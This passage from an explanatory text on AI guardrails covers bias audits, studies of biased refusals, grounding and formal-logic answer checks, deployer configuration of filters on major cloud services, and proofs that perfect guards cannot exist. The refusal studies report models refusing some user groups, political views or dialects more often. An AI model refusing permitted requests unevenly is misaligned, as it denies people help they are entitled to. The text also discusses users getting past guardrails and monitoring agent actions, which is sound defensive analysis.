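A filter can catch a biased sentence if the bias is in the wording. Current guard models catch hateful language well but often miss stereotypes that are politely worded. In *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025), Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 16.8 out of 100 on BBQ, a set of questions built around social stereotypes. A model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task scored 94.7, so better training can help filters catch many of the stereotypes they now miss.

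An output filter can't fix unequal treatment. Suppose an employer has a model summarise 1,000 job applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and end each summary with a recommendation to interview or reject the applicant. The filter passes all 1,000 summaries because none contains an insult or a stereotype. But the model recommends interviewing 300 applicants from group A (60%) and 240 from group B (48%). If both groups had the same chance of a recommendation, a gap this wide would occur in only about one in 7,000 such batches. The filter has no basis for blocking any of the rejections, because each may look reasonable by itself.

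The gap does not yet show that the model is biased, because the applicants in group A may have had more experience. To rule that out, an auditor changes only the group named and compares the results. The auditor takes 500 applications and makes two versions of each, identical except for the words that indicate the group. The model then processes all 1,000 versions. Suppose the totals are the same as before:

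| | Version B recommended | Version B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Version A recommended | 230 | 70 |
| Version A rejected | 10 | 190 |

Both versions list the same experience, so experience can't explain the gap. The recommendation changed in 80 of the 500 pairs, and 70 of those changes favoured group A. If the group made no difference and the changes came from random variation in the model's output, about 40 of the 80 would favour group A.

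*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) states the test formally. Let $C$ be everything in the prompt apart from the group, and let $T$ be a template that combines $C$ with a group. For two groups $a$ and $a'$, the auditor compares the model's behaviour on the prompts $x = T(C, a)$ and $x' = T(C, a')$. The test is based on an older standard called counterfactual fairness, which requires, for every outcome $o$,

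$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_a = o \mid Z = z, A = a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = o \mid Z = z, A = a).$$

Here $A$ is the person's actual group, $Z$ is what the system observes about the person, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction the system would have made if their group had been $a'$.

A model can pass the test on prompts without meeting this standard, a limitation that *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) notes for its own matched pairs. One reason is that a person's group can affect the rest of an application, such as the schools and clubs it lists. A model could treat both versions of every application identically and still mark applications down for listing a club whose members are mostly from group B.

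An audit can also miss bias if it tests only obvious cases. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how 11 models prioritised emergency calls when the religious appearance, gender or race in the description varied. It collected 19,800 classifications across 15 pairs of scenarios. In six scenarios, all about violence in progress, the gap between groups was close to zero for every model. All the measured bias came from the other nine, which were more ambiguous.

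### Bias in the guardrails themselves

Researchers have applied the same method to refusals. In an early example, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation began with a short biography of an invented user, followed by a request that the model refused only some of the time. The biographies varied in politics, age, gender, ethnicity and favourite American football team. GPT-4o classified the replies to more than 225,000 requests as answers or refusals.

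The largest differences concerned politics:

| Refusal rate | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a conservative position | 44% | 76% |
| Request for a liberal position | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse when the request did not match the user's stated politics. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers 5% to 10% more than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, depending on the kind of request. When users asked for prohibited information, such as how to cheat on a test, it refused women more often than men, and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups.

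The result for political requests is more reliable than the one for prohibited information. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each group, and the researchers compared different sets written for the same ethnicity. Refusal rates differed significantly between those sets on requests for prohibited information, but not on political requests, so some of the gaps between groups on prohibited information may come from details in particular biographies. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covered a single model that OpenAI has long since replaced. It also could not separate the effect of filters from that of safety training.

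Later studies varied the target of a harmful request. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 requests for demeaning text and wrote a version of each for 41 groups, giving 32,800 prompts. The three models they tested refused most often when the target was Jewish, Muslim or Mexican, and usually when the target was transgender. They refused less often for American, Canadian, French or Taoist targets. A policy against demeaning any nationality should protect the French too, though one might defend extra protection for groups that face more abuse. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro protected the same nationalities most strongly whether its adjustable safety filter was on or off, which suggests that much of the pattern came from training.

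Separate filters have their own biases. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google with about five million queries. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech, so they blocked people who were arguing against hatred or reclaiming a slur. They also missed hateful remarks that named no group, such as one that tied a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

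Dialect can have a similar effect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators. One of them, PromptGuard, blocked about 20% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 44% of those in African American Vernacular English. Spelling mistakes that changed the prompts by a similar amount did not explain the gap, and the filters treated Indian English almost the same as standard English.

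*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that language models refused more often when users stated that they were Black. Users who wrote in dialect got better answers than those who stated their identity, but the answers were also less sanitised, which left these users with less protection. Deployers who test only with stated identities may therefore not detect bias against a way of writing.

### Checking claims against a source

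Many business chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. A source-based guardrail then compares the reply with those passages. Microsoft calls its version of this check "groundedness detection".

One common method, used by a tool called RAGAS, splits the reply into single claims and has a language model judge whether the passages support each one. The score is

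$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{claims that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the reply}}.$$

A bank's assistant might write that a loan costs 6% a year, has no early repayment fee and is open to students. If the bank's document confirms only the first two claims, the score is 2/3. The deployer can block replies below some score or have the model rewrite them. *GSAR* (2026) criticises such scores for giving every supported claim the same weight, whether the support is an exact reading from a software tool or only general knowledge of the field.

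These checkers still make many mistakes. *HalluGuard* (2025) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's success rates on supported and unsupported claims. One checker, MiniCheck-7B, scored 77.4% across all the tests and 84.0% on those with retrieved documents. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), people had marked no error in about 19% of the answers that the detector flagged, and the detector missed 203 answers in which they had marked one.

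A checker can also flag trivial differences. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026), the sources supported 79% to 86% of claims on four sets of questions but only 67% on a set with short numerical answers. The researchers attribute much of that gap to differences in units or in the year of the data. When an answer has only two or three claims, one mismatch lowers the score a lot.

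When the documents don't contain an answer, the model may answer from what it learned in training. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) calls this a "grounding violation", even if the answer is correct. The researchers measure how often this happens by asking questions whose answers they have verified to be missing from the documents, so any answer counts as a violation. A source-based check should flag both correct and invented answers if the documents don't support them. That suits a bank that wants its assistant to state only what is in its documents, but it is much less useful for a general chatbot, where the user often wants a correct answer from training.

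A guardrail can look for inaccuracies without any reference documents by checking whether the model's answers are consistent. SelfCheckGPT has a model answer the same question several times and compares the answers, since invented details tend to vary between answers. However, a false claim that the model learned in training may appear in every answer.

The check measures only agreement with the source, so someone has to keep the source accurate. If the bank's document still lists last year's interest rate, the check gives a perfect score to a reply that repeats it and flags a reply with the correct rate.

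### Checking answers against formal rules

Refund policies and eligibility criteria often combine several conditions, and a reply can state each one correctly but reach the wrong conclusion. For such cases, AWS offers Automated Reasoning checks in Bedrock, which translate a policy document into formal logic and use a program called a solver to test each answer against it.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains the method with a fictional park's admission policy. A ticket costs $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season,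 and the chatbot answers no.

Without credits, the chatbot is right. The discount lowers the price to $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75. With credits, the discount is smaller and the price before tax is $38.125. But the visitor can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. The total with tax is $35.34, which is within the budget.

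To find such cases automatically, the system uses language models to translate the policy into a set of rules $M$, the facts in the question into premises $P$, and the chatbot's answer into a conclusion $C$. The solver then determines which of these holds:

- **Valid:** $M$ and $P$ together imply $C$.
- **Invalid:** $M$ and $P$ together imply that $C$ is false.
- **Satisfiable:** $C$ may be true or false, depending on something that neither the question nor the answer mentions.

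The chatbot's "no" is satisfiable, meaning that it could be right or wrong, depending on whether the visitor buys credits. The system returns an example of each case, which a model can use to correct the answer. The system has other results for contradictory premises and for text it can't translate reliably. To reduce translation errors, three language models translate each answer separately, and by default all three must agree.

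In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the company advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". It repeated the 99% figure in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The test by its own researchers gives a less flattering picture. They used 563 questions and answers about policy documents and checked each three times:

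| Method | Incorrect answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Language-model judge, three unanimous verdicts | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 21.1% | 86.3% |
| MiniCheck | 34.9% | 84.4% |

An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" for the checks, meaning only 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on that measure. The checks' accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4%, because they did not approve most of the correct answers.

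Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. At these rates, the formal checks would approve about 134 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, leaving 864 to be rewritten or handled by a person. MiniCheck would approve about 760 correct answers and 35 wrong ones. An airline that must honour every refund its chatbot promises might prefer the formal checks, but only if it has staff or software to deal with the answers they don't approve. Automatic rewriting helps somewhat. On policies from real businesses, three rounds of it raised the share of answers that the system judged valid from 9% to 46%.

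The translation into logic is the weak point. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example of the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". One translation accepts any valid credential, and another requires a certificate and a signed token. If the strict version was intended, the loose one will approve violations. In a study of 20 security rules at AWS, a common method that picks the most frequent translation chose an unsafe one in 25% of cases, and another common method did so in 10%. The researchers' method made no such errors on those 20 rules, but it made at least three on a further 152 statements.

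People can correct some translations by hand. When experts spent several hours revising the logic for Ryanair's refund policy, the share of correct answers that the checks approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test covered only one policy and 62 cases, many of which the experts had used during the revision. They also found questions that the policy left unclear, such as whether a passenger can claim a refund for a five-hour delay after taking the flight anyway.

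Even with a perfect translation, the check covers only what the rules mention. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The check may find the claim valid if the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine. The check returns its findings without blocking anything, and the deployer's software has to decide whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

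## How guardrails are customised

Businesses that build on a model can change much of what its guardrails do. They can choose which kinds of content to block and how readily, add their own forbidden words and topics, and decide what happens when a check flags content. The model's provider fixes some limits for everyone, and end users usually have only the choices that these businesses build into their products.

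### What a deployer can adjust

A deployer usually starts with a list of harm categories. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. Deployers can adjust a category only as a whole, so it matters how the provider groups harms. Microsoft has a separate category for self-harm, whereas Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* puts it under "dangerous content", along with weapons and illegal goods. A deployer whose app has to discuss self-harm on Google's service must therefore relax the filter for weapons and illegal goods too, although Google's fixed protections against dangerous weapons stay on.

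Each category has a threshold, but the thresholds apply to different measures. Microsoft's filters rate how severe a text is, Bedrock's rate the classifier's confidence that it is harmful, and those in Google's Gemini API rate how likely it is to be unsafe. Google's *Safety settings* compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe even though the second describes a worse injury, so a filter based on probability could block the first and allow the second.

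The names of the settings are confusing too. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* and AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* use the same three words in opposite senses:

| Setting | Foundry blocks text of this severity | Bedrock blocks text flagged with this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium or high | High only |
| Medium | Medium or high | Medium or high |
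| High | High only | Low, medium or high |

A developer who moved a product from Bedrock to Foundry and copied the settings would turn the strictest filter into the most lenient one. Microsoft also tells deployers who are setting up a guardrail to start out restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and to lower them later, but by its own definitions, higher thresholds are more lenient.

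Bedrock has a word filter that looks for exact matches. It comes with a list of profanities, and a deployer can add other words, such as the names of competitors. The deployer can also define up to 30 "denied topics" to block whole subjects. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* asks for a definition of at most 200 characters and up to five sample phrases for each topic. It warns against definitions by exception, such as "All contents except medical information". Denied topics are therefore a poor way to confine a chatbot to one subject.

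A policy in plain language is more flexible. Databricks, a data and AI company, sells a gateway that passes requests from a customer's software to various models. The deployer can write a rule of up to 5,000 characters, and a policy-reading judge applies it. A sample rule in Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* blocks questions about competitors. It flags a question about whether a rival's product is better, but passes a request from a customer who runs both products and only wants help with the settings. A word list would block both. Databricks recommends a separate guardrail for each concern, with examples of text that should pass and text that should not.

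The deployer also chooses what a guardrail does when it flags text. Databricks lets the deployer block the text, rewrite it, or only log the result. Google has two settings that let everything in a category through. With "BLOCK_NONE", the filter still rates the text so that the deployer's own software can decide what to do with it, while "OFF" also turns off the rating.

Services differ in what they do when a guardrail itself fails. If a check fails or times out, Databricks blocks the request. OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit, a free package that developers add to their own software, lets the request continue by default. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "fail-safe" mode, although it treats a check that never ran as one that found nothing. Developers can switch to a strict mode that raises an error instead. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Foundry also completes the request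 without filtering and attaches an error message to the result. The user then gets an unchecked answer unless the deployer's software looks for that message.

### Who may change what

Google's fixed protections cover child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. They run on every prompt and reply, and no app setting can turn them off. Google also blocks replies that might expose sensitive personal data, such as bank account numbers. All Microsoft customers can adjust the thresholds for its four main harm categories, but they need the same approval to make those filters report content without blocking it as they do to turn them off. AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* describes looser moderation for two of Amazon's own models, available to businesses with an approved use. These businesses still can't change the controls that protect children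 and privacy.

Providers also watch for abuse separately from any guardrail the deployer sets up. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes how AWS does this for other companies' models. AWS normally keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review whatever a classifier flags. For OpenAI's models, apart from four open ones, it keeps only the flagged traffic. AWS may suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't answer its questions.

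Within the provider's limits, a large company has its own chain of authority. Its central security team may want one minimum standard for every product, while each product team wants settings that suit its users. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) introduced a tool for this, which lets administrators impose a guardrail on some or all of the company's accounts. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains how it combines with other guardrails. If $B$ is the set of texts that the guardrails together block, then

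$$B = B_{\text{organisation}} \cup B_{\text{account}} \cup B_{\text{application}}.$$

A product team can add to what the company blocks but can't remove anything from it. If two guardrails set the same control differently, the stricter setting applies.

In Foundry, the more specific guardrail replaces the more general one. A developer can name a guardrail in a single request, and it overrides the one attached to the model:

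$$B = \begin{cases} B_{\text{request}} & \text{if the request names a guardrail} \\ B_{\text{model}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

One line of code can therefore loosen a filter that a colleague set more strictly, within the range that Microsoft allows. A company's administrators can define minimum controls for all its models and list exceptions. Microsoft then scans the models for compliance, although the first results may take a while. Model Armor, Google Cloud's tool for screening prompts and replies, enforces minimums before a configuration is saved. According to *Configure floor settings*, developers can't save one that is less strict than the minimum, or "floor", that applies to them.

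All these services make their settings available to developers and administrators, not to users of the finished product. A deployer can still offer users some choice. For example, Foundry accepts a different guardrail with each request, so a storytelling app could offer a family mode and an adult mode and send the name of the matching guardrail each time. The deployer would write both guardrails, within the limits Microsoft permits.

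### The same order inside the model's instructions

Providers also train their models to rank instructions by who gave them. In the December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, the highest rules are "root" rules, which neither developers nor users can override. System-level rules, which only OpenAI can vary, come next, followed by the developer's instructions and then the user's. Guidelines come last, and the model may set them aside if the context suggests it should.

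Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar order. Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it further within what the business allows. For example, a user can ask for blunt feedback, or ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when there is no sign of danger. Under the constitution, Claude should be more wary of instructions that unlock a behaviour than of instructions to be more careful.

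A few of the constitution's rules protect users from the business. Even if the business instructs otherwise, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. If someone's life is at risk, it should refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information.

Both documents are more flexible than Bedrock's rule, under which lower levels can only add restrictions. A business may loosen one of the model's defaults if the provider permits it, and may let its users do the same. This flexibility requires the model to judge each case, and it can misjudge. Even when the model responds correctly, for example when Claude gives a user emergency advice, the deployer's output filter may block the response before the user sees it.

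### Five services compared

The services start from very different positions:

| Service | Before the deployer changes anything | What the deployer can turn off alone | What it can't turn off alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | Blocks the four main harms from medium severity upwards; jailbreak and copyright checks are on | Jailbreak and copyright checks | The four harm filters |
| Amazon Bedrock | No guardrail until the deployer creates one | Every filter in its own guardrail | AWS's abuse detection |
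| Google Gemini API | Adjustable filters are off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | All the adjustable filters | Protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons |
| OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit | No checks until the developer installs and configures it | Every check in the toolkit | OpenAI's separate checks on its own models |
| Databricks Unity AI Gateway | No guardrail until the deployer adds one | Every guardrail it has added | Databricks lists no fixed guardrail |

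Microsoft turns on four harm filters by default, while Google leaves all its adjustable filters off. Google cites "the model's inherent safety", meaning that it relies on training for ordinary cases and considers the extra filters unnecessary for most apps. That may well be right for a recent model, but it leaves developers who keep the default settings without a second layer of protection if that training fails.

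Turning off Foundry's copyright checks can also reduce a customer's legal protection. Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over a model's output, but for certain uses only if those checks stay on. Other useful checks are off by default, including those that detect personal data, claims that a source doesn't support, and malicious instructions hidden in documents.

Unlike the other four, OpenAI's toolkit runs in the developer's own software. It includes ready-made checks for jailbreaks, personal data, web links, invented facts and off-topic questions. It also works with other companies' models, and even with a model on the developer's own computer, where no provider can add its own checks.

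Every check takes time, which gives deployers a reason to use fewer. Microsoft estimates that each point at which a guardrail examines text adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. OpenAI's toolkit runs some input checks while the model generates its answer, which shortens the user's wait, but the deployer may pay for an answer that is then blocked. Databricks allows up to three guardrails that block text and one that rewrites it at each stage, and it can't stream replies if any guardrail checks the output.

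### What providers enforce and what they only advise

Some limits are built into the provider's software and deployers cannot override them, as with Google's limits on child exploitation content. Much of the documentation is advice. Google tells deployers to test their thresholds carefully, and Microsoft recommends red teaming, but the service will run even if a deployer does neither. Usage policies are binding, but the provider can act on a breach only after noticing it.

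*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines how reliable such controls are. It sorts twenty controls on models in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to practical use. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. Because that rating covers only whether the technology exists, the paper also considers how each control would perform against a hostile developer, deployer or user, or someone who retrains the model. The favourable ratings hold only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Retraining can remove controls inside a model, but controls on the provider's platform can survive it.

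The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. But readers can easily confirm from the services' own documentation that the guardrails depend on the deployer's cooperation. A filter that the deployer can turn off restrains only the deployer's users, so it can't stop a deployer that means harm.

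### A pharmacy chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer questions about its medicines. The chatbot must discuss overdoses, because customers will ask what to do after taking too much. It should stay on the subject of medicines and the pharmacy's services, and cite the leaflet in the packet. These requirements each depend on a different setting, and guardrail services handle them differently.

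By default, Foundry's self-harm filter blocks questions and replies rated medium severity or higher. The category covers deliberate harm, so a message about an accidental overdose, such as "I took my tablets twice by mistake", should pass. "How many of these are dangerous?" is harder to classify because it could come from a worried parent or from someone thinking of suicide. If the filter blocks the question, Foundry returns an error without passing it to the model, so someone in danger might get a technical message instead of help.

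Foundry has separate filter settings for questions and replies. The pharmacy can set the question filter to "high", the lenient setting, and leave the reply filter at "medium". Both customers' questions then reach the model, which can give the leaflet's advice and an emergency number. However, more dangerous questions could also reach the model, leaving only its training and the reply filter to stop a harmful answer. The reply filter could also block the leaflet's own paragraph on overdoses. If the chatbot streams its answers, the text might stop halfway through the warning. The pharmacy's software should therefore respond to every block with a message that includes the emergency number.

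To keep the chatbot on topic, the pharmacy could list subjects such as investments and legal advice in Bedrock's denied topics, but any off-topic subject it forgot to list would get through. A rule in Databricks can instead describe what is on topic and flag everything else, but the judge receives only the customer's latest message. After a question about a child's cough syrup, the follow-up "What if she's only four?" mentions no medicine and could look off-topic. The pharmacy can add an example to make the judge pass short follow-ups, but some off-topic messages will then pass too.

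Bedrock can check replies against the leaflet by scoring how well the source supports each one. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two versions of this check. The default, called Classic, lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. Suppose the leaflet sets a limit of eight tablets a day and a customer has taken six. The score drops for "You can take two more today", which is an inference, and for "I understand that you're worried", which isn't in the leaflet. If the leaflet has no emergency number, a reply that adds one scores lower still, and the check may block that sentence even though it is the most useful one in the reply.

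The pharmacy has two remedies. It can add a page of emergency contacts to the source, since Bedrock combines all the sources it receives before comparing them with the reply. It can also use the Standard version, which allows for reasoning and conversation but requires the pharmacy to let AWS process the text in other regions, which may be a problem for health data. For reasoning and conversation, AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7, and Bedrock blocks replies that score lower. A lower threshold would block fewer good answers but let through more that the leaflet doesn't support.

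The labels this check needs can cause a less obvious error. The pharmacy's software has to mark which text is the leaflet and which is the customer's question, and Bedrock's other filters skip text with those labels. Skipping the leaflet is useful, because its warnings might otherwise trigger a filter. But the other filters also skip the customer's question unless the software adds a second label that marks it for checking.

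A reply can score well without citing its source, so the system prompt needs an instruction to name the leaflet and section. A simple pattern can check that each reply names both, but neither the score nor the pattern shows that the section is the right one.

The remaining settings can also go wrong in both directions:

| Setting | If too strict | If too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked words | A list of rival brands blocks a question about taking two medicines together | The chatbot recommends a rival's products |
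| Removing personal data from replies | The filter deletes the emergency line's phone number | A reply repeats a customer's address |
| When a check fails to run | An urgent question gets an error | An unchecked answer reaches the customer |
| Keeping logs | Staff can't find out what the guardrails got wrong | The logs fill up with customers' health questions |

Databricks' ready-made filter for personal data replaces phone numbers with a placeholder, so it could remove a pharmacy's own number from the chatbot's replies. The pharmacy could avoid this by applying the filter only to what customers type. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that text a guardrail has blocked still appears in full in Bedrock's logs if the deployer has turned them on.

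Each check may seem accurate enough by itself, but their errors add up. If the pharmacy runs $k$ checks that each wrongly block a share $f$ of harmless exchanges, and their mistakes are independent, the share that at least one of them blocks is

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

With six checks and $f = 1\%$, the result is 5.9%, or about 59 exchanges in every 1,000, compared with 10 for a single check. In practice the checks will sometimes make the same mistake, which lowers the figure. To measure the actual figure before customers are affected, the pharmacy can run the checks in a mode that only logs results and read what they would have blocked.

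### Local control or fixed limits

The argument for letting deployers choose is that the right setting depends on the use. A pharmacy needs to discuss overdoses, which a children's homework app does not. Google gives the example of a video game whose dialogue may include more dangerous content than other apps would accept. Microsoft argues that one default won't suit every AI agent because each has its own purpose. To show developers a filter's error message, Microsoft uses an example request about chopping tomatoes to practise "your knife skills". A recipe site would want that request to pass, and is better placed than Microsoft to notice if it is blocked.

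Deployers also lose customers when guardrails block harmless requests (false positives). A provider that applies one fixed rule to everyone may not notice the problem for some time, and nobody else can correct it in the meantime. Anthropic's biology filter blocked many harmless questions until the company narrowed it.

However, some deployers will use this freedom carelessly, and the services make mistakes easy. "High" means opposite things in Foundry and Bedrock, and two of the five services let text through unchecked by default when a check fails. Even administrators who follow instructions can make mistakes. AWS's tutorial on company-wide guardrails advises them to stop product teams from choosing which part of a prompt the guardrail inspects, but its sample policy leaves that choice with the teams.

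Clearer labels and safer defaults would fix much of this without taking any choice away from deployers. They would not stop a deployer that wants to cause harm, such as a company set up to run scams, because it will turn off every filter it can. Only limits outside the deployer's control can stop it. An honest deployer may also have too little reason to be strict, because it loses money when a filter blocks a customer, while a harmful request that the filter misses may hurt a stranger.

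One reply is that determined offenders can run an open model on their own hardware, where a provider's limits don't apply. Ansari treats such models as a gap in providers' controls. This weakens the case for fixed limits on anything an open model can already do. The argument is much weaker for a provider's most capable models if nobody outside the company can download them.

A stronger objection is that fixed limits are also sometimes wrong, and the deployer cannot correct them. Google's block on replies that expose account numbers protects people from leaks, but it could also stop a bank's assistant from showing customers their own account numbers, and the bank has no setting to change that.

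The best test of whether a deployer should be able to change a guardrail is probably who would suffer from a mistake. If a pharmacy's topic filter is too loose, its chatbot may give someone a lasagna recipe, and the pharmacy can tighten the filter the next day. Nobody outside the business needs protection from that. If a filter on weapons advice is too loose, the victims have no say in the deployer's settings and may never have heard of the company. Fixed limits make sense for filters like this, even if they cause some wrong refusals.

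Self-harm falls between the two, because the person at risk is the deployer's own customer and both kinds of error can be fatal. As a compromise, Microsoft lets every customer adjust the self-harm filter but requires approval to turn it off. The same problem can arise inside a company. If a supermarket group owned the pharmacy and imposed Bedrock's strictest filters on all its accounts, the pharmacy's developers could not loosen them and would have to persuade head office to give the pharmacy's account its own policy.

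## How reliable guardrails can be

Guardrails let some forbidden text through and block some harmless text. Better engineering can reduce both errors, but Amer, Kinczel and Long proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026) that for some rules no guardrail can eliminate both at once. The proof does not show how often guardrails make these errors in practice. Only tests can measure that, and their results vary widely.

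### When a perfect guardrail can exist

The proof uses a simplified model of a chatbot and its guardrail:

- A *generator* $G$ turns a prompt $u$ and a seed $r$, which fixes its random choices, into a text $G(u, r)$. It is *full* if it can produce every finite string of characters from some prompt and seed.
- A *policy* $B$ is the set of all forbidden strings. It is *decidable* if some algorithm can take any string, finish after a finite number of steps, and report correctly whether the string is in $B$.
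- A *guard* $F$ is a program that takes a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. It is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both.

A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything. The theorem concerns exact guards, which are both sound and permissive. For a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

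If an algorithm can decide the policy, the guard can run it on each output and block whatever is forbidden. For the other direction of the proof, suppose that an exact guard exists and someone wants to know whether a string $w$ is forbidden. The guard also needs a prompt, so they run the generator on one pair of prompt and seed after another until it produces $w$. This search must end, because a full generator can produce every string. They then give the guard that prompt and $w$, and its answer is correct because an exact guard is right about every possible output. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy, so a policy that no algorithm can decide has no exact guard.

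Every guard for an undecidable policy errs on infinitely many strings. If it erred on only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A sound guard, which never lets a forbidden text through, therefore blocks infinitely many permitted texts. The same limit applies to a guard that is a language model, because it is still a program.

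### Banned phrases and program behaviour

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy. Software can check for every listed phrase in one pass through a text, taking a number of steps proportional to the text's length. A guard can therefore enforce the list exactly, but it will still block harmless uses of a listed phrase.

A rule about what a program will do, however, can be impossible to apply perfectly. Suppose a guard could perfectly apply the rule "block any program that would delete the user's files when run". For any program $M$, we could write a second program that first runs $M$ with no access to the files and then deletes them. The second program deletes the files if and only if $M$ eventually stops, so the guard's decision would reveal whether $M$ stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no such guard can exist.

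The guard can check whether a program deletes files within its first million steps by running it for that many steps in an isolated copy of the system. This can't show that the program will never delete files, because one that has deleted nothing so far may still do so later.

Amer and colleagues extend the argument to every rule that depends only on what a program does, unless the rule forbids all programs or none. They also prove that no guard can block every false statement of arithmetic and pass every true one. They acknowledge that several of these results are close to older ones. Their contribution is to state exactly when a perfect guard is possible.

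### Limits of the theorem

Real chatbots stop at some maximum length, so they are not full generators. They have a finite number of possible outputs, and a table with the right verdict for each would be an exact guard. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the table would need about $10^{5000}$ entries. The theorem doesn't rule out a much smaller exact guard for a particular chatbot.

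For rules about program behaviour, though, short outputs can be as hard to judge as long ones. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample to an unsolved mathematical conjecture and delete the user's files if they find one. Nobody could be sure whether the code would ever delete the files without settling the conjecture.

The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. A model writes some texts far more often than others, so for any small $\delta$ a finite set of texts makes up more than $1-\delta$ of its output. A guard that passed the permitted texts in that set and blocked everything else would never let a forbidden text through, and it would wrongly block less than a share $\delta$ of the output. Even for an undecidable policy, then, a guard could in principle wrongly block only one in a million of the model's texts. Building such a guard is hard because it requires sorting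 the texts in the set correctly, which no single algorithm can do for every such set.

A low average error is less reassuring when someone is trying to defeat the guard. If a share $\alpha$ of uses are attacks, each attack succeeds with probability $\sigma$, and each success causes a loss of at least $\lambda$, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. If one use in 100,000 is an attack and one attack in 100 succeeds, a billion uses would include about 100 successful attacks on average, even if the guard made no mistakes with other users. Determined users have got past guardrails, and Anthropic concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that full resistance is probably impossible for any model.

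Checking an agent's actions can work where checking text fails. A monitor can examine each command as a program runs and stop the program just before it deletes files, without having to predict the deletion in advance. This monitor is exact if its designers can list the harmful actions beforehand and it can see and stop every action. It doesn't help when an ordinary action delivers harmful content. Sending an email, for example, is harmless in itself, so the monitor would have to judge the email's content, which brings back the original problem of checking text.

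Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling what agents can do over judging the text used to request it. They also advise against rules that a system must "never" produce text with a certain meaning or effect. A better rule would set a tolerated error rate and specify the kind of use and attacker it applies to.

### Error rates in tests

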